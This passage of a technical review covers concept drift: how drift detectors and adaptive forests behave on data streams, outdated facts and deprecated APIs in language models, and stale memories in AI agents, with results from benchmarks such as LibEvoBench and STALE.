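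Khan and Sadaoui also found that the model mattered more than the detector. On artificial streams with abrupt changes, a Hoeffding tree paired with any of 11 detectors had an average AUC of 0.58 to 0.69 (0.5 is chance), and most of these averages were within a few hundredths of one another. Adaptive Random Forest, an ensemble of trees, scored 0.94. The comparison can't show whether the detectors helped, because no single model was tested without one. It does show that a detector poorly matched to the model can lower the score. On a stream of network traffic, naive Bayes scored 0.80 with nine of the detectors but only 0.38, worse than chance, with the other two.

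### When keeping all the data fails

On the two insect streams, the forest trained on recent data was more accurate than the one trained on all past data, by 6.6 points on the stream with abrupt changes and 3.4 points on the one with incremental change. Forgetting old cases can therefore help, even though the forest trained on all past data did well elsewhere. Resetting a model after an alarm adds new cases to its training data and removes old ones, and these two changes don't always help on the same streams.

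In *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) tested trees that learn case by case, with and without drift detectors, against ordinary decision trees retrained from scratch every 50 cases, using 24 streams. The best retrained trees ranked clearly higher. A tree trained on the latest 500 cases had an average rank of 5.2, against 7 for one trained on everything. The trees that learn case by case did noticeably better on three streams, including Electricity and Forest Covertype, where neighbouring labels tend to match.

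Their new method, the Time Neutralising Tree, treats the arrival time of each training case as an extra feature. If, among articles about houses, "before or after June" separates relevant from irrelevant ones much better than any other feature, the tree compares the labels from different periods with the most recent ones and drops the housing articles from periods that don't match. It keeps the older articles on other subjects, and can bring back the dropped ones at a later retraining if the old concept returns. With a limit of 500 cases, this method had the best average rank, 4.8.

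Although it has no separate drift detector, the Time Neutralising Tree tests for change within each region of the inputs. Its results support the view that forgetting should be local, but they don't show that a system can work without testing for change.

Keeping all past data can hurt predictions, as results on the artificial stream Hyperplane show. In this stream, the boundary between two classes keeps moving while the inputs stay the same, so all the drift is real. A random forest trained on all past data had a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of only 0.39, compared with 0.52 for the detector-free Mondrian forest and 0.72 for Adaptive Random Forest. The ordinary random forest rose to 0.76 when Gower-Winter and Krempl's new method filtered the training data first. That figure may be too high, since Hyperplane was one of five streams they used to choose the method's settings. The unfiltered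 forest's score doesn't depend on those settings.

### How an adaptive model can hide a change

If a model corrects itself after a change, an outside monitor may never detect the change. Minato and colleagues studied this with an Adaptive Random Forest of ten trees and a CUSUM monitor that tracked the forest's errors. They explain that the monitor reports a change only if it accumulates enough excess errors to reach its threshold before the forest brings its error rate back down. Otherwise, the monitor's sum starts to fall again and the change goes unreported.

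Let W be the number of cases for which the forest's error rate stays high, Δe the rise in the error rate, δ the monitor's tolerance and λ its threshold. If the monitor's sum starts at zero, Minato and colleagues' bound implies that the monitor misses the change with a probability of at least 1 − ε whenever

λ ≥ (Δe − δ)·W + √((W/2)·ln(W/ε)).

The first term is the average accumulated evidence, and the second allows for luck. Suppose the news classifier were an adaptive forest that recovered from its 15-point rise after 120 articles. With δ = 0.005, the average evidence is about 17 and the allowance for luck is about 22. Any threshold above their sum, 39, would then miss the change at least 95% of the time. That includes the threshold of 50, which detected the change in a frozen classifier after 345 articles on average.

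The evidence of a change grows with the size of the change up to a point, then shrinks because the forest recovers faster from large changes. In simulations, the highest value of the monitor's sum averaged about 33 for rises of 19 to 25 percentage points, but 19 for a rise of 50 points. This explains the results at three thresholds.

| Monitor's threshold λ | Changes detected |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nearly all rises above 15 points, but with many false alarms on noisy streams |
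| 25 | None below 11 points, 92% near 33 points, 4% at 50 points |
| 50 | Fewer than 1% at any size |

To find out which part of the forest removed the evidence, Minato and colleagues replayed each stream from the moment of change with different parts of the forest switched off. Ordinary learning in the surviving trees accounted for 98.6% of the reduction in excess errors, the first tree replacement for 0.71%, and later replacements for 0.56%. Yet the replacements greatly affected detection. With a rise of 33 points and a threshold of 50, the monitor detected 49 of 100 changes when the forest could not replace any trees, 18 when it could replace one, and none when it worked normally. This is probably because the monitor's sum was already close to the threshold, so a small loss of evidence was enough to keep it from getting there.

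After the largest change, a forest without internal detectors stayed about 24 points less accurate than the adaptive one, so the 98.6% figure doesn't mean that the detectors, which trigger replacements, add almost nothing to accuracy. The split between learning and replacement also depends on the order in which the experimenters switched the parts back on. The internal detectors might help partly by raising false alarms, much as frequent resets help. The forest replaced a tree about every 170 cases even when nothing had changed, and young trees have less old data to outweigh.

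On noisy streams, an adaptive forest can instead cause an outside monitor to raise false alarms. When a false alarm inside the forest brings in an untrained tree, the forest makes a burst of errors, which the monitor may flag as a new change. On an insect stream with one gradual transition, a Page-Hinkley monitor raised 7 alarms when applied to a single Hoeffding tree and 86 when applied to the adaptive forest.

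Minato and colleagues consider several remedies, including a lower threshold and a monitor that compares windows instead of adding up errors. A threshold of about 22 detected abrupt rises of 20 to 40 points within their limit on false alarms, but no threshold met that limit for rises below 12 points. The running example's 15-point rise lies outside the range they calibrated. On simulated financial data, ADWIN, which compares windows, detected 1,063 of 1,080 changes in an adaptive forest, while Page-Hinkley detected none. KSWIN, another window method, detected all of them, but it raised eight or nine false alarms per thousand cases on streams with some normal level of error.

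A third option is to monitor a forest that doesn't adapt. The Page-Hinkley monitor detected 913 of the 1,080 changes with such a forest, but using that forest for predictions lowers accuracy by as much as 24 points after a large change. Running it beside the adaptive forest, only as a source of errors for the monitor, should avoid that loss but would take more computing. Minato and colleagues also suggest letting the outside monitor decide when the adaptive forest may replace trees. They have not tested this, and the monitor would have to hold back ordinary learning as well, so the forest would recover more slowly.

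None of this shows that the forest predicts badly. It recovered so quickly that the monitor had little to detect. The harm falls on people who rely on the monitor to learn about the change, and who may take the lack of an alarm to mean that nothing happened.

### How detectors perform when the changes are known

Accuracy can thus improve after a false alarm and recover without any alarm. Defenders of detectors can reasonably answer that accuracy is the wrong measure of detection. Cerqueira and colleagues make this point in their 2026 benchmark. They note that accuracy after retraining depends on both the quality of the detector and the adaptability of the model, and they take this as a reason to test detectors differently. Gower-Winter and colleagues start from nearly the same premise but take it as a reason to doubt detectors.

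Cerqueira and colleagues' benchmark puts known changes into seven real datasets. Each trial shuffles the cases to remove any existing drift, then introduces one change at a random point. A model keeps learning throughout, and an alarm counts as correct if it comes within a set number of cases of the change, from 500 to 2,500 depending on the dataset. For each dataset, they chose the detectors' settings using the other six, so that no detector was tuned to the data used to judge it.

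The table shows the results for label swaps, in which all cases of one class take the label of another. This is real drift with no change in the inputs. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, recall is the share of changes detected, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Detector | F1, abrupt | Recall, abrupt | Precision, gradual | Recall, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
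| STEPD | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| ADWIN | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| GMA | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| CUSUM | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| DDM | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| Page-Hinkley | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

SEED and STEPD, which both compare recent results with older ones, were the most consistent detectors across the four kinds of change, but more than three quarters of their alarms on gradual label swaps were false. GMA detected every change by raising alarms almost constantly. A version of the detector ABCD that monitors only the inputs had an F1 of 0.98 when the change reordered the features and 0 when it swapped labels, because swapping labels doesn't change the inputs.

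These results show that an alarm is not reliable evidence of a real change. Detectors may do even worse on real streams, because shuffling removes the autocorrelation and seasonal patterns that can cause false alarms. However, the benchmark monitors a model that keeps learning, and a change would leave more evidence if the model were frozen. In a smaller test on the electricity data, CUSUM's F1 was 0.37 with naive Bayes but zero with Adaptive Random Forest. The blind spot would explain the difference, though CUSUM also did poorly with some models that had no internal detectors.

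Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) show in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* that the choice of model can change how detectors rank. They scored detectors on one artificial stream with gradual changes, using a measure that rewards long gaps between false alarms, short delays and few missed changes. With naive Bayes, DDM scored 29.6, CUSUM 14.2 and ADWIN 10.4. With a Hoeffding tree, CUSUM scored 40.4, ADWIN 8.8 and DDM 1.1. DDM's average gap between false alarms fell from 238,456 cases with naive Bayes to 1,408 with the Hoeffding tree.

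For their main benchmark, they therefore replaced the usual classifiers with a very simple one that predicts the most common recent label in each region of the inputs. They tested ten detectors on 16 streams with known changes. ADWIN detected the largest share of changes but raised many false alarms, while Page-Hinkley and DDM raised few false alarms but were slow to detect changes. No detector was best on every measure. Gradual changes were generally harder to detect than abrupt ones, as in Cerqueira and colleagues' results.

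The two benchmarks also differ in ways that affect the rankings. Iovine and colleagues left every detector at its default settings, whereas Cerqueira and colleagues found that tuning helped most of them. If a detector raises five alarms after one change, Cerqueira and colleagues' measure of precision counts all five as correct, while Iovine and colleagues count the first and ignore the rest. A claim that one detector is better than another therefore means little without the model, the settings and the scoring rule.

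### When an alarm is worth having

The experiments that favour scheduled retraining assign no penalty to each retraining. A rough calculation for the news classifier shows the effect, assuming that one change occurs per 10,000 articles and that retraining immediately restores the old error rate. Retraining every 50 articles leaves a change uncorrected for 25 articles on average, which adds just under four errors. The detector that raises an alarm at four errors in a block of twenty takes 34 articles to detect a change, which adds about five errors. The schedule is therefore better if retraining carries no penalty, but it retrains 200 times for each change, while the detector retrains only about nine times, including false alarms. The detector becomes the better choice once the penalty for each retraining exceeds about 0.007 of an error.

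Retraining a small model may take very little computing, but the amount grows quickly if the model retrains on all past data. On the electricity stream, which has 45,312 cases, retraining every 50 cases means processing about 20 million cases. On Forest Covertype it would mean processing more than three billion, so Gower-Winter and colleagues retrained only every 5,000 cases there to save computing. Gower-Winter and Krempl also accept that storing a whole stream is sometimes infeasible. The forest trained on recent data avoids these problems. It processes each case about once and still had a median rank of 4.

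Labels and approval usually cost more than computing. All the methods in these comparisons receive every label, so the results don't apply directly to a system that pays an expert for each one. A hospital or bank that must check every new model before using it cannot retrain every 50 cases. For such organisations, a detector that prevents a hundred needless retrainings may be valuable even if half of its alarms are false.

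Other users want the alarm itself. A factory needs to know when a sensor has failed, and retraining a model on the faulty readings could hide the failure. Most detectors give such users little help, because their alarms show only when the errors increased. Gower-Winter and colleagues say that their findings do not make drift detection pointless, and they want detectors to report where and how the data changed. For the news classifier, such an alarm would identify houses and holiday homes as the subjects affected, so the editor could check a few recent articles on them before anyone retrains the model.

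## Outdated facts in language models

The news classifier eventually receives a label for every article, so its errors can be counted. A language model, which produces text by predicting one word or word fragment after another, receives no labels after its release. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that the vast majority of providers don't change a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it learned, after its release date. If a country then changes its prime minister, the model keeps naming the old one. A user may correct it, but the weights stay the same unless the developer later trains on that correction.

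When a fact changes, the same question has a new correct answer. This is real drift with no change in the inputs, so the model's probabilities cannot reveal it. If the question includes a date, its correct answer stays the same, as with "Who was prime minister in March 2023?" But a model cannot have learned the answer for any date after its training text ends.

### Knowledge cut-offs

Developers usually publish a knowledge cut-off, the date at which a model's training text ends. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) lists October 2023 for GPT-4o and September 2024 for GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, when its newest training text was about eleven months old. If people use the model for a year after release, that text is 17 months old on average during use. If an office changes hands at a constant rate, once every four years on average, the chance that it has a new holder after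 17 months is about 30%.

A model's knowledge of a subject can be older still. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) defined a model's effective cut-off for a source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that the model matches best. To find it, they collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and chose the month with the lowest average perplexity, a measure that is lower the better a model predicts a text. RedPajama, an openly documented model, was trained on data that included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but it best matched the articles of mid-2019.

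Cheng and colleagues searched the training data for the cause. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's data came from versions older than 2023. Much of it came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, whose 2023 collections still contain Wikipedia text from as early as 2016. Software for removing duplicates had missed many copies, some of which differed only in spacing or citation numbers. Models trained on another collection, the Pile, closely matched the March 2020 version of Wikipedia because the Pile's developers had deliberately included it three times. Models trained on a version of the Pile without the repeats had an earlier effective cut-off. This comparison is good evidence that the cut-off depends on the number of copies as well as the date of the newest one.

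Suppose one person held an office for five years and a successor took over six months before the cut-off, with equal coverage every month. About 91% of the coverage names the first person, and the successor would need five years in office to receive as much. A real model can do better than a simple count of names because it also learns from dates and words such as "former". But ordinary training rewards it for predicting old and new passages alike, much as the fixed-world learner gave old and new results equal weight.

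van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, applied the perplexity method to five newer models. They also proposed another measure. They gave each model the words "In [year] there" and found the first year for which a present or future verb was more probable than a past one.

| Model | Training text ends | Best-matching Wikipedia version | First year with present or future tense |
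|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | December 2023 | October 2018 | 2023 |
| OLMo2-7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 2024 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | December 2023 | November 2020 | 2022 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |

Across 13 models, the tense measure's estimate of when the training text ended was off by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for perplexity. The tense measure is therefore better for estimating an unpublished cut-off. However, the perplexity result may be more informative about outdated facts, because it indicates which version of a page influenced the model most. Neither measure tests facts directly. The original collection of articles also ends in April 2023, which could account for up to eight months of the gap.

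Questions about dated events, by contrast, can show a clear cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that Grok-4 answered well on events from the start of 2021 to late 2024, after which its accuracy dropped sharply and its refusals rose. One likely reason is that the model has not learned an older answer to a question about a new event, as it has when a country changes prime minister.

Stated cut-offs can also be too early. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a GPT-4o model from August 2024 that gave its cut-off as October 2023 and responded that it had no information about later events. The paper found that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past the stated date, so asking the model isn't enough to establish how recent its knowledge is.

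### Deprecated interfaces in generated code

Many programming rules were once correct but changed on a documented date. A software library is a collection of ready-made functions, and its interface, or API, is the set of names and parameters that other programs use to call them. When a library's developers deprecate a function, they advise against using it and usually name a replacement. The old function may keep working for several releases before they remove it. For example, SciPy, a library for scientific computing, once offered a `histogram` function in its main namespace, but programmers must now call NumPy's version directly.

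Deprecated API calls remain common in the public code that models learn from. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites a finding that programmers eventually replace only 22% of deprecated calls. It also cites a test in which 37.4% of the calls predicted by GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, were deprecated.

An old library call is still right in the many projects that deliberately stay on an old version of the library. The version is a hidden context, like the workload in Widmer and Kubat's computer cluster, and knowing it is enough to determine the right call.

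*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can use that information. The benchmark has about 124,000 items from 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, three widely used Python libraries. Models had to fill in a missing call in real code, name a function from its description, or recall a function's full list of parameters. The benchmark separates stable functions, which stayed the same in every version, from evolving ones, which developers added, removed or changed. The overall score combines the results for both groups and subtracts penalties for uneven performance across versions and for answers that belong to another version. The table shows the best model from each family, plus a second one from OpenAI.

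| Model | Stable functions | Evolving functions | Gap | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 | 67.9 |

Scores on evolving functions fell as versions got newer, while scores on stable functions hardly changed. The models' cut-off dates did not explain the decline. The decline fits the counting account, since programmers have had less time to publish code for recent versions. Larger Qwen models scored higher, but their scores fell at the same rate. The main tests did not allow extended reasoning. When Cipollone and colleagues allowed it for three models, scores rose, but the gap still widened from release to release.

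Stating the library version in the prompt did not measurably improve accuracy, but adding a description of the required function raised it by 10 to 20 points. The description also identified which of several plausible functions the programmer wanted, so this gain is weaker evidence that documentation corrects outdated knowledge.

When models chose the wrong function, they usually named a different function that existed in the requested version or one that had never existed, and rarely one from another version. Outdated knowledge was more visible in the parameter lists, where generally 6% to 14% of parameters came from other versions.

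Running the code can supply some of the missing labels. A call to a removed function fails immediately, and a coding assistant can read the error message and look for the replacement. But a deprecated function that still works produces no such error. Cipollone and colleagues point out that an assistant looks up documentation only when it recognises a gap in its knowledge, and a familiar call that runs gives it no reason to.

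### When the prompt contradicts the stored answer

Users can put newer text in the prompt, but the model may still give its stored answer. *ClashEval* (2024) studied this conflict in models that are now old. It found that the higher the probability a model gave to its own answer, the less often it used the one in the prompt. Accepting false text was a more common mistake than rejecting correct text. When only the prompt's answer was right, GPT-4o used it 90.3% of the time and Claude Opus 90.1%. When only the stored answer was right, GPT-4o kept it 32.7% of the time and Claude Opus 58.5%.

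These figures also show when always accepting the supplied text would be more accurate. If a share w of the conflicting texts is right, this policy is right with probability w, while Claude Opus is right with probability 0.901w + 0.585(1 − w). The policy therefore does better than Claude Opus only if more than about 86% of the conflicting texts are right, and better than GPT-4o only if more than about 77% are. But the wrong stored answers in this test were not necessarily outdated, and models may behave differently when a stored answer was once correct and widely repeated.

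*Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (2025) cites earlier findings that models can follow supplied facts when the text is coherent and unambiguous. But in its own tests, on two new benchmarks of changing facts, models had difficulty resolving conflicts between the supplied text and what they had learned.

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, tested two open models on invented updates, such as a statement that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*. They prompted the models to use only the numbered statements supplied and to treat higher numbers as newer. Given the update and three unrelated statements, both models gave the updated answer to all 74 questions. When the old fact, that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote the play, replaced one of the unrelated statements, Qwen2.5-7B answered 33 questions correctly and Qwen3-14B answered 65.

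The first result shows that instructions and clear text can override stored knowledge, at least in these two models. The second is harder to interpret because many of the old statements matched real-world knowledge, so the errors could come from the old statement, the model's training or both. Poikarayil and colleagues suggest repeating the test with unfamiliar names or a reversed order.

Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the same conflict in code in *When LLMs Lag Behind*. They collected 270 changes to eight Python libraries and asked 11 older models, including CodeLlama and GPT-4o mini, to write examples that used the new interface. When the models were given only a short note describing the change, an average of 74.6% of their examples made some use of the update, and 42.6% of those ran. Adding full documentation raised the figures to 92.9% and 66.4%. Multiplied together, each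 pair of figures implies that the share of all examples that both used the update and ran rose from about 32% to about 62%.

The models had more trouble with functions whose parameters had changed than with deprecated or entirely new ones. Ashik and colleagues suggest that such small changes conflict more strongly with what the models learned. Asking the models to reason first and then check their code against the documentation added another 11 percentage points to the share of adopted examples that ran.

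Using only the old interface was rare under the best prompt. It happened in about 32 of the 2,970 examples, or 16.4% of the 195 that ignored the update. Far more examples attempted the update but failed to run, often because of wrong parameters. Some of those parameters may have been left over from the old interface, but the figures suggest that it is easier to get a model to attempt an update than to apply it correctly.

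### Whether keeping a confident answer is a mistake

The supplied text may itself be false, so a model that always accepts it is easy to mislead. Suppose that the stored answer was right at the cut-off, that the fact has since changed with probability c, and that the supplied text is false with probability f. If the text contradicts the stored answer, and we ignore the case where both are wrong, the odds that the text is right are

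c(1 − f) / ((1 − c)f).

In the earlier example, c is about 0.3 for the holder of an office. If 5% of texts are false, the supplied answer is right about 89% of the time. For the length of a river, c might be 0.001, and at the same error rate the supplied answer would be right only about 2% of the time. A model should therefore use the supplied answer for the office holder but keep its stored answer for the river.

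The model's probability for its own answer can't be used as c, because it depends largely on how consistently the training text supported the answer. That consistency is evidence that the fact was once true, but doesn't show whether it has changed since. For example, the model will give a high probability to the name of a long-serving prime minister even if an election has since removed them from office. A better policy would consider how often that kind of fact changes, how much time has passed since the cut-off, and who wrote the new text and when.

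General instructions to trust the prompt are a poor way to handle outdated facts. *Task Matters* (2026) found that open models relied more on the supplied text when it was repeated or had explanations added. This improved performance on tasks that needed only that text but reduced it on tasks that also needed stored knowledge.

### What each remedy leaves out of date

Retrieval searches a collection of documents for relevant text and adds it to the prompt. It can provide a new fact as soon as someone publishes it, but the model's weights stay the same, so the old answer can return whenever the system doesn't search or finds nothing useful. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) describes a coding assistant that failed a version-specific task, computing a Bessel function, even though it could search the internet for the correct function call.

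Retrieving more text can make a model less accurate. In another test by Poikarayil and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45% to 32% when the limit on retrieved text rose from 64 to 512 tokens (words or word fragments), although the newest statement was always included. They recommend marking replaced facts as inactive. The same problem arises in the external memories that some AI agents keep.

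A narrower method checks generated code against a list of deprecated calls, replaces any it finds and has the model continue. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) notes that this leaves the outdated knowledge in the weights and adds work each time the model runs. The method also misses any change that isn't on the list.

Continued training changes the weights, but the new text has to outweigh what the model has already learned. OLMo2's developers trained it first on a large web collection and then on a smaller, selected one. According to van Adrichem and colleagues, the second stage moved the year implied by verb tense from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one. Yet both finished models matched the 2018 version of Wikipedia best. A model's use of tense can therefore imply a recent year while much of its knowledge is years older.

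Lighter training had less effect. When van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on examples with altered years, the year implied by verb tense matched the target in only one model. In 94.6% of cases, stating the year in the prompt changed the year that models gave when asked, but it changed the year implied by verb tense in only 1.7%. A correct answer to "What year is it?" is therefore weak evidence that an update has reached the rest of the model.

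Editing changes selected weights to alter one piece of knowledge without retraining the whole model. It suits a known change to a single fact, but it can miss other forms of the same knowledge. In van Adrichem and colleagues' tests, edits aimed at verb tense brought the year implied by the model's tenses to within six years of the target but barely changed the year the model stated. Editing can also correct only the facts that someone has identified as outdated.

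Unlearning aims to suppress an old answer. PROD, a method for code, takes probability away from the deprecated call and spreads it over the rest of the vocabulary. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* points out that earlier work did not consistently check whether each model produced the deprecated call before trying to remove it. The paper compared methods on how well they suppressed old calls, produced current ones and preserved other abilities, and found that GD gave the best overall balance. But if unlearning succeeds completely, the model can no longer help a project that still uses the old version. For such projects, it would be better for the model to keep both calls and learn which versions each belongs to.

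## Outdated memories and skills in AI agents

Outdated facts in a model's weights stay there until someone retrains or edits the model. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it call tools, act on the results and carry a job across many sessions. Many agents also keep knowledge in notes outside the weights, and they can edit these notes within seconds. The notes still go out of date because the agent first has to work out which ones are no longer true.

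### What agents store

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, sorts an agent's memories into records of past events, facts, preferences and procedures. A fact is often a short sentence, such as "The user cycles to work". Procedures are usually called skills. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill by four parts: a condition for when it applies, a policy that selects the actions, a stopping condition, and an interface through which the agent calls it. The policy may be written instructions, code, a trained controller or a mixture. When a request arrives, the agent typically searches its stored memories and adds the best matches to the model's prompt, or runs the stored code.

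Each entry is a learned rule and can go stale like any other. Ding and colleagues give the example of a summary written months ago that overrides fresh evidence because the search ranks it higher. They also found that research focuses more on collecting and retrieving entries than on correcting or removing them. The 19 systems that Jiang and colleagues tabulate show the same imbalance. Storage is a primary concern in ten of them, and in only one of those ten, CRADLE, is evaluating and updating the stored entries also a primary concern. Their literature search mostly ended in February 2025, so newer systems may do better.

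### When one remark is enough

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an assistant that they enjoy cycling to work every day. Months later, the user mentions breaking a leg while playing basketball and asks how to recover. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant that later plans the user's commute should not suggest the bicycle.

The change is real drift, because the same request now has a different correct answer. But the methods for data streams are little help here. DDM needed about 98 labelled cases to detect the change in the news classifier, and this user may ask for a commute plan only once. A single remark about the broken leg is enough if the assistant infers that the user can't cycle. Two years of daily cycling would not weaken that conclusion, because the habit doesn't make it possible to ride with a broken leg.

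The leg will also heal, so the cycling memory may become valid again within months. An assistant that deleted it would have to relearn the habit.

Chao and colleagues call this an implicit conflict and define it formally. Let a be an attribute of the user, such as their means of commuting, and let vₒ(a) be the value that an old message supports. A new message mₙ creates an implicit conflict if two conditions hold:

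- Together with general knowledge K, the new message implies that the old value no longer holds: mₙ ⊨ ¬vₒ(a), given K.
- No message since the old one, including mₙ itself, states this outright.

In a direct conflict, both messages concern the same attribute. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In a propagated conflict, the new message changes one attribute, which invalidates another, as when the broken leg invalidates the commute.

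The definition requires strict implication, but some of the examples support only a probable conclusion. In one, a user who had settled in Portland later finds that dry heat has driven a bark scorpion indoors and into a boot. The user has probably moved but could be on a long visit, so it would be sensible for an assistant to ask which.

### How STALE tests an agent

The STALE benchmark has 400 scenarios, half with direct conflicts and half with propagated ones. Language models wrote and checked the old and new messages, and the researchers then reviewed and edited them. Each pair of messages appears in a history of 50 conversations, about 150,000 tokens long, that contains nothing else relevant to the changed attribute.

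Three questions follow each history, for a total of 1,200. The first is a direct question about whether the old fact still holds, such as whether the user still commutes by bicycle. The second is a request based on the assumption that it does, such as one for a maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The third is an everyday request that mentions neither message, such as one for a commute plan for the week. The assistant passes the third only if its advice fits the new situation.

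Chao and colleagues gave ordinary language models the whole history. They also tested memory frameworks, which store notes from each conversation and retrieve some of them for each question. All the frameworks ran on GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the percentage of questions each system passed, including CUPMEM, the researchers' own prototype.

| System | Overall | Asked outright: direct | Asked outright: propagated | False premise: direct | False premise: propagated | Everyday request: direct | Everyday request: propagated |
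|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 55.2 | 92.0 | 69.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 31.3 | 76.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39.0 | 23.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 22.4 | 41.0 | 25.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 42.0 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.7 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14.6 | 36.0 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 9.8 | 20.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 6.5 |
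| GPT-4o-mini (shortened history) | 8.7 | 30.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 1.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (shortened history) | 2.6 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| LightMem | 17.8 | 52.5 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 7.5 |
| mem-0 | 8.3 | 17.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 6.5 |
| LiCoMemory | 7.6 | 15.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Zep | 6.0 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.0 | 3.0 |
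| A-mem | 5.1 | 13.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| CUPMEM | 68.0 | 91.0 | 89.0 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 32.0 | 43.0 |

Gemini-3.1-pro had the best overall score of any existing system, at 55.2%. It recognised 92% of direct conflicts when asked outright, but gave suitable everyday advice in only 71% of the same scenarios. Propagated conflicts were harder for nearly every system. These scores date from May 2026 and may become outdated, because in both the Gemini and Qwen families the larger model scored more than twice as high as the smaller one.

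False premises lowered scores the most. On direct conflicts, Qwen3.5-27B passed 76% of the outright questions and 4% of those with a false premise. Some of these failures may be reasonable. The question is the newest message, and in it the user says they ride every day, which is some evidence that the leg has healed. Chao and colleagues placed each question at a time when the new situation should still apply, but a model cannot infer that with certainty. Even so, a good answer would mention the injury before offering a maintenance plan.

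Another language model graded the answers. On 240 answers that people also graded, its grades matched theirs 95.8% of the time. It accepted two of the 133 answers that people rejected. Among answers to everyday requests, it rejected seven of the 42 that people accepted, so the scores for those requests are probably a little too low.

### Finding the new fact and still using the old one

Chao and colleagues checked whether memory frameworks fail these tests because their search misses the new message. They examined LightMem, the best of the existing frameworks, which retrieved the new message for 77.5% of the outright and false-premise questions. When it retrieved the message, it still failed 56% of the outright questions and 99% of the false-premise questions.

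The failure began when LightMem stored the new message. In 60.5% of cases, the old memory was among the three entries that LightMem retrieved for comparison, but it flagged only 3.3% of those old memories for an update, so both versions stayed in the store. In one scenario, the user had moved from Seattle to Austin. The system correctly said that the user had moved when asked directly, but when asked for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, it ranked the old memory first and the best Austin memory tenth, and gave advice about Seattle.

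Poikarayil and colleagues found a similar pattern in tests with numbered statements. With the smallest amount of retrieved text, Qwen2.5-7B answered every question correctly when the fact had never changed. When an older version existed, it answered only 26% correctly, although the newest statement was always present. These updates were explicit, so difficulty inferring a hidden link can't explain all the failures.

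### Outdated memories and the actions they cause

An outdated memory matters most when an agent acts on it. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested agents on customer support, computer operations and personal assistance. A user establishes a fact in one session, such as an agreed refund, and in the harder tasks a later session changes it. The final session requires an action that depends on the latest value, and a program checks whether the agent carried it out. Agents with no memory completed none of the tasks that depended on earlier sessions.

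The table shows the results for changed facts with GPT-4.1-mini. Each range covers the three kinds of work.

| What the memory supplies | Tasks completed after a fact changed |
|---|---|
| Full transcripts of earlier sessions | 95–100% |
| Passages retrieved by similarity of meaning | 35–70% |
| A summary rewritten after each session | 70–100% |
| A list of facts in which new values overwrite old ones | 75–100% |
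| The list of facts plus retrieved passages | 50–80% |

Retrieval did worst because it returned old and new values together without indicating which was newer. Adding retrieved passages to the list of facts made the list less useful, since the passages brought back values that the list had overwritten. With other models and repeated runs, retrieval's success rate on changed facts ranged from 30% to 95%, while the summaries and lists of facts stayed between 70% and 100%.

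The transcripts did well partly because each history had only four to six sessions and the users stated the changes openly. In STALE, the histories are about ten times as long and the users never state the change. Most models did badly on them even with the whole record in the prompt. Transcripts also cost more. In each kind of work, the most economical memory produced 2.7 to 3.9 times as much extra success per extra dollar.

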